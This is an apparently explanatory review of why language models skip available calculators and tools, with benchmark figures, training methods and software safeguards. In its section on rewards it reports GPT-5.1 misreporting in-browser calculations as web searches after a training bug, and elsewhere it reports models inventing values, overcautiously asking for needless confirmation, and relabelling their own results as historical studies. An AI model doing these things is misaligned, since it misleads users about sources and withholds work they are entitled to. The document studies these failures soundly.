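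Withholding answers lowers the share of wrong ones even when the answers are picked at random, so the fair comparison is with random withholding. If a share w of all answers is wrong and the system withholds a share a of them at random, wrong answers fall to w(1 − a) of the original total. Gurram's monitor, which withholds suspicious answers, reduced GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% by withholding 33.5% of its answers. Withholding the same share at random would have left 37.1%, so selecting suspicious answers accounts for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points.

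Those figures come from the unreliable text search. Under the log check, the monitor looks worse than random selection. It withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of those tasks wrong, compared with about 130 expected from a random selection of the same size.

A refusal can be the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to give about 17% of the values that Zhu and colleagues asked for, and GPT-6 Astra about 18%, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some of those values were not in the filings, so a benchmark should report correct and incorrect refusals separately.

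### Averages, undefined values and uncertainty

Agreement is defined for three of the six answers to the investment question, and two of those three agree, a rate of 67%. The rate would be 33% if the undefined values counted as failures and 83% if they counted as passes. Dixit and colleagues report an observation consistency of 0 for the untrained model, although it apparently made no calls. A reader could easily conclude that it always got the results wrong. It is better to leave such a value blank and state how many calls the rate covers.

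Undefined values also affect averages. In the table of six answers, the mean of the four column rates is 62.5%, while the mean of the six answers' scores is 59.7%. Both are correct, but the first gives the agreement column a quarter of the weight even though only half of the answers have a value there.

Rates are easiest to compare when they cover the same tasks. Saxena and Upadhyay use the same 1,000 problems in every condition for a given model and task, so a change in the delegation rate can't come from a change in the problems.

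A rate also needs an uncertainty interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 21% to 94% for 2 agreements in 3 calls, and 61% to 72% for 200 in 300.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but benchmark questions often come in groups. If a model doesn't know a medical formula, it will probably fail every question that uses it. With n cases in groups of m and a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

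n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* shows how much correlation between cases can widen an interval. In one comparison on 1,100 cases, Qwen2.5-7B did 5.9 percentage points better with a solver than with the reference method. Treating the cases as independent gives an interval of 3.2 to 8.7 points. But the correlation within groups was 0.23, which reduced the effective sample to 206 cases (the formula gives about that number for groups of 20). Allowing for the groups widens the interval to between −0.1 and 12.6 points, so the solver may not have helped.

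## Why models skip the tool, and what changes their behaviour

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a model doesn't use a calculator it has, but much of their evidence comes from other tools, such as web search. The harness that runs the model can also be the cause. In Gurram's study, for example, the harness accepted an answer that a model had written before its tool call ran. The explanations below concern the model itself.

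### Grading that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on a hard exam. A model can't always tell false statements from true ones, so it learns to produce some false ones. Later training doesn't remove the habit, because most tests reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

A test's scoring can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong answer or no answer gets nothing. A model whose guess has a probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by not answering, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should then answer only if p is above 50% when the penalty is 1 point, or above 75% when it is 3 points. Kalai and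 colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the leading benchmarks instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

Their argument fits invented bank balances better than wrong arithmetic. A true balance of 6,240.15 looks no different from a false one, so a model that hasn't looked it up can only guess. In arithmetic, the question determines the answer, so a wrong result is a calculation error rather than a missing fact. But the point about grading still applies, because a model without a calculator that is unsure of 12,750 × 1.037^10 loses no marks by writing a number.

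Grading of this kind doesn't explain why a model would skip an available calculator. If the model is right with probability q when it calls the calculator and p when it guesses, calling earns q points on average and guessing earns p, so calling scores higher whenever the calculator improves accuracy. The calculator greatly improved Gemma3-27B's accuracy on the long products in *To Call or Not to Call*, so a model trained on such products should quickly learn to call it.

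Mistral-Small was far less accurate on word problems when it was forced to call the calculator. Rewarding a model like this for correct answers to word problems would teach it to skip the calculator. That would be reasonable for word problems, but the model might then also skip the calculator on long products, where it would help. Mistral-Small did rarely call the calculator on long products, which fits this explanation. The explanation is still speculative, because the study didn't examine how developers had trained the models.

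In the experiments with gene-insertion plans, the models almost entirely stopped inventing values when the prompt told them not to. This shows that a model can withhold a number, which fits the argument that grading teaches models to guess but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for how many points each gets for answering "I haven't calculated this".

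### Rewards for the wrong kind of call

Developers can also reward tool use itself, but this can go wrong. GPT-5.1 did calculations in the browser and passed them off as web searches, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". According to OpenAI, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI found the behaviour with an evaluation built from people's conversations with GPT-5, the previous model, and reports that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

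If someone asked such a model the investment question, it might enter the calculation in the browser, get 18,335.71 and reply as if it had consulted a website. The user would get the right number but be misled about its source, and anyone judging the model by its number of tool calls would think it had been careful.

The case is good evidence that rewards shape tool calls, but it is limited as an explanation for why models skip them. The bug produced extra calls, whereas skipping would require a reward that discourages calls, such as a penalty for each one. "Most of the deceptive behaviour" is also not a rate, since it could be most of a very small number. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the obvious way to check it would be to train the same model again without the bug.

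In Dixit and colleagues' experiments with a real calculator, adding rewards for tool use raised the model's Tool Score but hardly changed its accuracy. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore change how often a model uses its calculator without noticing.

### One sentence that changes the decision

A model might also skip the tool because it is overconfident in its ability to answer without it. Saxena and Upadhyay tested whether expressed confidence affects the decision. They stopped a model just before it finished reasoning about a question and added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", as if the model had written it. The model then continued and either answered or called a tool. Everything before the added sentence was the same in both versions, so the sentence must have caused any difference in how often the model called a tool.

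Neither of their two tasks involves calculation, so there are no separate results for calculators. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza* (he died 11 years before it began). Its tool is a web search. MuSiQue has questions that require combining two facts. Its prompts already contain the necessary passages, and the tool picks out the most relevant one.

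The table shows some of the results. A change of decision counts as right if the model switches to the tool on a question it fails unaided, or to its own answer on a question it gets right unaided. The last column shows how many changes would have been right if the model had changed its decision on randomly chosen questions.

| Model and task | Calls, no added sentence | Calls after confidence | Calls after doubt | Right changes | Right changes if random |
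| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.8% | 13.4% | 79.9% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 58.2% | 39.4% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, MuSiQue | 18.7% | 18.2% | 21.8% | 35.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 80.5% | 57.0% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 32.5% | 26.6% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 33.0% |

All nine open models called the tool more often after a sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence, on both tasks. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changes were right, about 2 points more than if the changes had been random.

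Saxena and Upadhyay conclude that models respond strongly to the sentence but use it poorly. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the sentence is the same for every question and so can't show which ones are hard. A model that always obeyed it would do exactly as well as random selection. To do better, the model would have to ignore a sentence expressing doubt when it can answer the question, and one expressing confidence when it can't.

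The runs without an added sentence are better evidence that models misjudge their own ability. The targeting gap is the call rate on questions the model fails minus the call rate on questions it solves. In these runs, the median gap was only 5.6 percentage points, the largest was 26.6, and one was slightly negative. For GPT-OSS-120B on long products, the gap was around 40 points. The models are different, but calculations may also be easier to judge, since a product of five three-digit numbers looks hard, while the wording of a factual question doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

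Saxena and Upadhyay also replaced the tool with an "expert" that the prompt described as free and always right. The open models still answered between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves. Gemma4-E2B, for example, answered 83.5% of the MuSiQue questions itself. When it had no tool, it had failed 45.1% of those questions, compared with 48.8% of all the MuSiQue questions, so it chose which questions to answer itself hardly better than chance.

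This makes it harder to blame the models' reluctance on bad tools or the effort of writing a search query, but it doesn't prove overconfidence. The models may have given little weight to the claim that the expert was always right, or training may have left them with a habit of answering whenever the prompt contains the necessary text. That habit would fit the results across tasks, because most of the models answered far more MuSiQue questions than StrategyQA questions on their own.

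The models may also not be responding to the meaning of the added sentence. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" usually made little difference, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's call rate on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the confident sentence did. Perhaps any sentence that sounds like a conclusion can make that model stop and answer. Confidence or doubt had a smaller effect in most cases when it was attributed to an expert instead of the model.

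If calculators work the same way, telling a model to doubt its arithmetic would mostly make it call the calculator more often for all problems, including 20 + 20. A better approach is to express doubt only when another signal predicts that the model will fail. Sun and colleagues' Probe&Prefill does roughly this. It uses the model's internal state to decide whether to start the reply with a sentence about needing a tool.

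### Training with a calculator

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. A model that never opens the calculator therefore never learns that it helps. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* addresses this by forcing some calculator calls during training.

One training method takes one of the model's attempts, finds a point where "calculate" would be a likely next word, opens the calculator there and lets the model finish. If all the ordinary attempts at a problem fail, training uses the difference between the score with the forced call and the score without it. A forced call that turns a wrong answer into a right one therefore makes the model more likely to open the calculator at such points. If at least one ordinary attempt succeeds, training uses only comparisons among the ordinary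 attempts.

The researchers also changed how the model operates the calculator. The model chooses an action that opens the calculator, instead of writing an expression between tags. It can then only press buttons until it presses the equals sign, which returns it to ordinary text.

They tested both changes on Calc-Bench, a set of four tasks that count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly. *Arithmetic* has sums written partly in words. *Countdown* gives the model four numbers and a target. To reach −4212 from 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4, for instance, it can calculate 2900 − 5911 − 1205 + 4. A version of GSM8K has larger numbers, and the fourth task is to count digits. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, with the last two columns showing averages per Countdown attempt:

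| Training | Arithmetic | Countdown | GSM8K, larger numbers | Calculator calls | Numbers entered that the question didn't contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% | 2.8% | 20.6% | – | – |
| Example calls, then rewards | 70.8% | 48.5% | 30.6% | 3.16 | 0.69 |
| Rewards | 64.7% | 49.2% | 30.4% | 15.10 | 0 |
| Rewards and forced calls | 61.5% | 38.3% | 46.8% | 4.85 | 0.74 |
| Rewards, forced calls and buttons | 69.2% | 75.2% | 48.5% | 11.25 | 0.001 |

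All four kinds of training with a calculator improved the results greatly, and the full method did best overall. On plain arithmetic, though, the model given ordinary training on example calls scored slightly higher. On the word problems, nearly all of the full method's advantage came from the forced calls. On Countdown, its advantage came from the buttons, and forced calls with tags did worse than rewards alone. In a separate comparison on Countdown, however, forced calls raised the score of a model that used tags from 58.2% to 67.2%. The benefit of forcing calls evidently depends on the rest of the training.

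More calls didn't mean better results either. The model trained with rewards alone made the most calls but often tried combinations by brute force. The model trained on examples sometimes did part of the calculation in its text and entered the wrong result in the calculator. In the investment example, a model might work out the growth factor itself as 1.444107 instead of 1.438095 and use the calculator only to multiply it by 12,750, getting 18,412.36. The log would contain a real call and the answer would match its output, even though the model had made up the growth factor.

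Calc-Bench can't show whether the models learned when to use a calculator, because it scores only the final answer. Training also did little to encourage this, because it rewarded correct answers equally with or without an unnecessary call. The method could therefore produce a model that calls the calculator for everything, which may be fine for calculations that someone will later have to check.

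#### Labels for what the model can do alone

To train a model to call a tool only when necessary, developers first have to find out what it can do without one. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes two ways to estimate this, both of which have the model answer the same question several times. One measures how much the answers agree and treats agreement as a sign that the model knows the answer. The other measures the answers' average accuracy.

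If a model gives the correct answer to 127 × 82, which is 10,414, in seven out of ten attempts, its accuracy is 70%. A model that gives 10,314 every time has an accuracy of 0, but the agreement method would rate it as certain because its answers all match. Agreement is useful for questions without a reference answer, but developers can generate as many correct arithmetic answers as they want with a calculator, so they have little reason to rely on agreement for arithmetic.

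Accuracy isn't a perfect label either, because a calculator corrects only some of the word problems a model gets wrong. A model trained to call the calculator on every problem it fails would learn to make many calls that don't help. For word problems, a better label would be how much a call changes the score, which is similar to the label used in training with forced calls.

### Taking the decision away from the model

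Developers who don't want to depend on the model's judgment can make the software decide. The three systems below do this to different degrees.

#### Three layers in Grid-Mind

Shamseldein added three safeguards to Grid-Mind, the power-grid assistant, after DeepSeek-R1 invented the limit of 127 MW.

- The prompt tells the model never to state a specific quantity for part of the grid unless it came from a simulation in the current conversation or is a well-known published standard.
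- Before the model sees a question, a program checks whether it asks for the maximum capacity at a connection point or for the best point to connect. If so, the software runs the capacity search itself. If a detail is missing, it asks the user.
- After the model replies, another program looks for text patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no analysis tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning that suggests running a simulation.

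The prompt works only if the model follows it. The forced search can't be skipped, but it covers only capacity questions that the program recognises. The final check covers the whole turn rather than each number, so one voltage simulation would exempt an invented capacity in the same reply. It also ignores numbers near certain phrases, such as a reference to an industry standard, and it could miss a number written in words, such as "a hundred and twenty-seven megawatts". Even when the check catches an invented number, the number stays in the reply.

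In Shamseldein's small test, the models invented no numbers even without the forced search and the final check. Adding these safeguards cut the average response time from 94 to 28 seconds with DeepSeek-R1 and from 36 to 25 seconds with DeepSeek-V3, presumably because the software no longer had to wait for the model to decide whether to search.

The evidence is better for a similar rule about missing information. In 15 requests, the user left out the connection point, the amount of power or the type of connection. The assistant handled only 2 correctly when the model decided whether to ask. After Shamseldein tightened the software's own check for missing details, the assistant handled all 15 correctly.

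The stricter rule can also make an assistant skip its tool, out of excessive caution rather than overconfidence. In the full test, the assistant chose the right action for only 11 of the 16 requests that contained all the details. In most of the five failures, it asked for information it didn't need. GPT-4o was even more cautious. In a test of eight complete requests, it kept asking for confirmation and never ran the assessment.

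#### Programs that do all the arithmetic

*CIFQA* goes further. It answers questions about fixed deposits, savings that earn a set rate for a set period. A language model identifies the type of question, extracts details such as the amount and the period, and plans the calculation. Python programs look up the rate and do all the arithmetic, and the language model writes the reply. An answer counts as correct if it is within 1 rupee of the reference. The table shows the results for 101 calculation questions:

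| System | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| CIFQA with Llama-Scout-17B | 95.54% |
| CIFQA with Llama-70B | 89.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.66% |
| Gemini 3 | 70.30% |
| CIFQA with Llama-8B | 68.81% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45.05% |

The three versions of CIFQA use the same programs, so the 27-point gap between the best and the worst must come from the language models. The smallest model presumably extracted the wrong details or planned the wrong calculation, and exact arithmetic couldn't correct those errors. CIFQA with this model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 did without CIFQA.

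*CIFQA* nevertheless calls every wrong answer to these questions an "arithmetic hallucination". By that definition, the version with Llama-8B has an arithmetic hallucination rate of 31.19%, even though its language model does no arithmetic. The label therefore can't support the paper's claim that unreliable arithmetic is the main problem for the other systems.

The comparison with the commercial models is also hard to interpret. The paper says in one place that they ran in their normal chat interfaces with access to tools, and in another that they had to answer without external computation. The results compare a specialised program with a general one if the commercial models could run code, but a system that has a calculator with systems that have none if they couldn't. Several percentages also imply that some answers were counted as half correct (95.54% of 101 is 96.5), although the criterion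 for correctness doesn't include partial credit.

The most informative experiment removes parts of the programs. Without the rule for interest periods that run across leap years, CIFQA got only 12 of the 25 relevant questions right. Without the rate lookup, it got about 77% of all the calculation questions right. The programs are therefore valuable because they contain the bank's rules as well as because they multiply correctly. A general calculator would multiply just as well, but the model would have to supply the rules.

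#### Medical calculators in a chatbot

Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, gave GPT-4o eleven medical calculators, including ones for kidney function and the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. Each calculator comes with a description of its purpose and inputs, and the software retrieves the most relevant description for every question. This makes the decision easier, but the model still decides whether to call a calculator and which one.

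The researchers ran each test conversation five times and graded the replies by hand. When the questions were in full sentences, 86.4% of the chatbot's replies were correct, compared with 61.6% for GPT-4o without the calculators. In medical shorthand ("pt" for patient, "yo" for years old), the figures were 79.2% and 62.0%. The chatbot was also faster on these questions, but each one cost about 3.6 cents, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 cents.

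Wrong calculation results fell from 16.8% of replies to none with full sentences, and from 18.0% to 2.4% with shorthand. With full sentences, this drop accounts for about two thirds of the chatbot's advantage. The rest comes from better handling of the conversation, such as asking for missing details, and may be due more to the prompt and the descriptions than to the calculators.

Kumar and colleagues found no wrong results, but in 2% of replies to full sentences, the chatbot assumed a value for a required input instead of asking for it. They count this as a separate kind of failure, but a doctor would still receive a precise score based partly on a guess. They check that every input is present and of the right type, but a plausible made-up value would pass that check. They conclude that the chatbot isn't accurate enough for clinical use.

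The design may also be hard to extend. The medical website that supplied the list of calculators has more than 200, while OpenAI recommends giving a model no more than 20 tools. With hundreds of similar calculators, choosing the right one could become a bigger problem than deciding whether to use one.

### Errors that a calculator can't prevent

Even if the software makes a model use a calculator every time, the answer can still be wrong:

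| Error | In the investment example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong input | Entering 37% instead of 3.7% | Showing the user the inputs before or with the result |
| Wrong formula | Using simple interest | A tool that contains the formula and the rules for applying it |
| Misreported output | Writing 18,353.71 instead of 18,335.71 | Software that inserts the result into the answer |

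Wrong inputs are the hardest errors to eliminate, because using a calculator requires turning ordinary language into numbers. All of the chatbot's wrong results with medical shorthand involved the same calculator, the Wells criteria for blood clots in the lungs. The calculator worked correctly each time, but GPT-4o had given it the wrong values. A range check would catch an age of 430 but not a "yes" that should have been a "no". Displaying the inputs would let a doctor who reads them notice the mistake.

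Calculators built for a specific domain can prevent many wrong formulas. A tool that asks for the deposit, the rate, the number of years and how often interest compounds leaves the model less room for error than one that evaluates any expression. The model can still pick the wrong tool, and the tool's developers can make mistakes. A mistake in a shared formula affects every user, but testing the code can reveal it, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

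Misreported numbers should be the easiest errors to prevent. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' software already replaced the digits after the equals sign with the calculator's result, and a modern application could insert 18,335.71 into a sentence the same way. Kumar and colleagues instead have GPT-4o mark the calculator's output with asterisks, which users can rely on only if the model marks the right text.

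Inserting the number doesn't guarantee that the words around it are true. Grid-Mind stores its results and gives them to the model with later questions. During development, the model sometimes described a simulation it had run earlier in the same conversation as a "historical study", which made a single result look like independent evidence. Shamseldein added a note to the prompt about where the results came from, but this fix again depends on the model following instructions.
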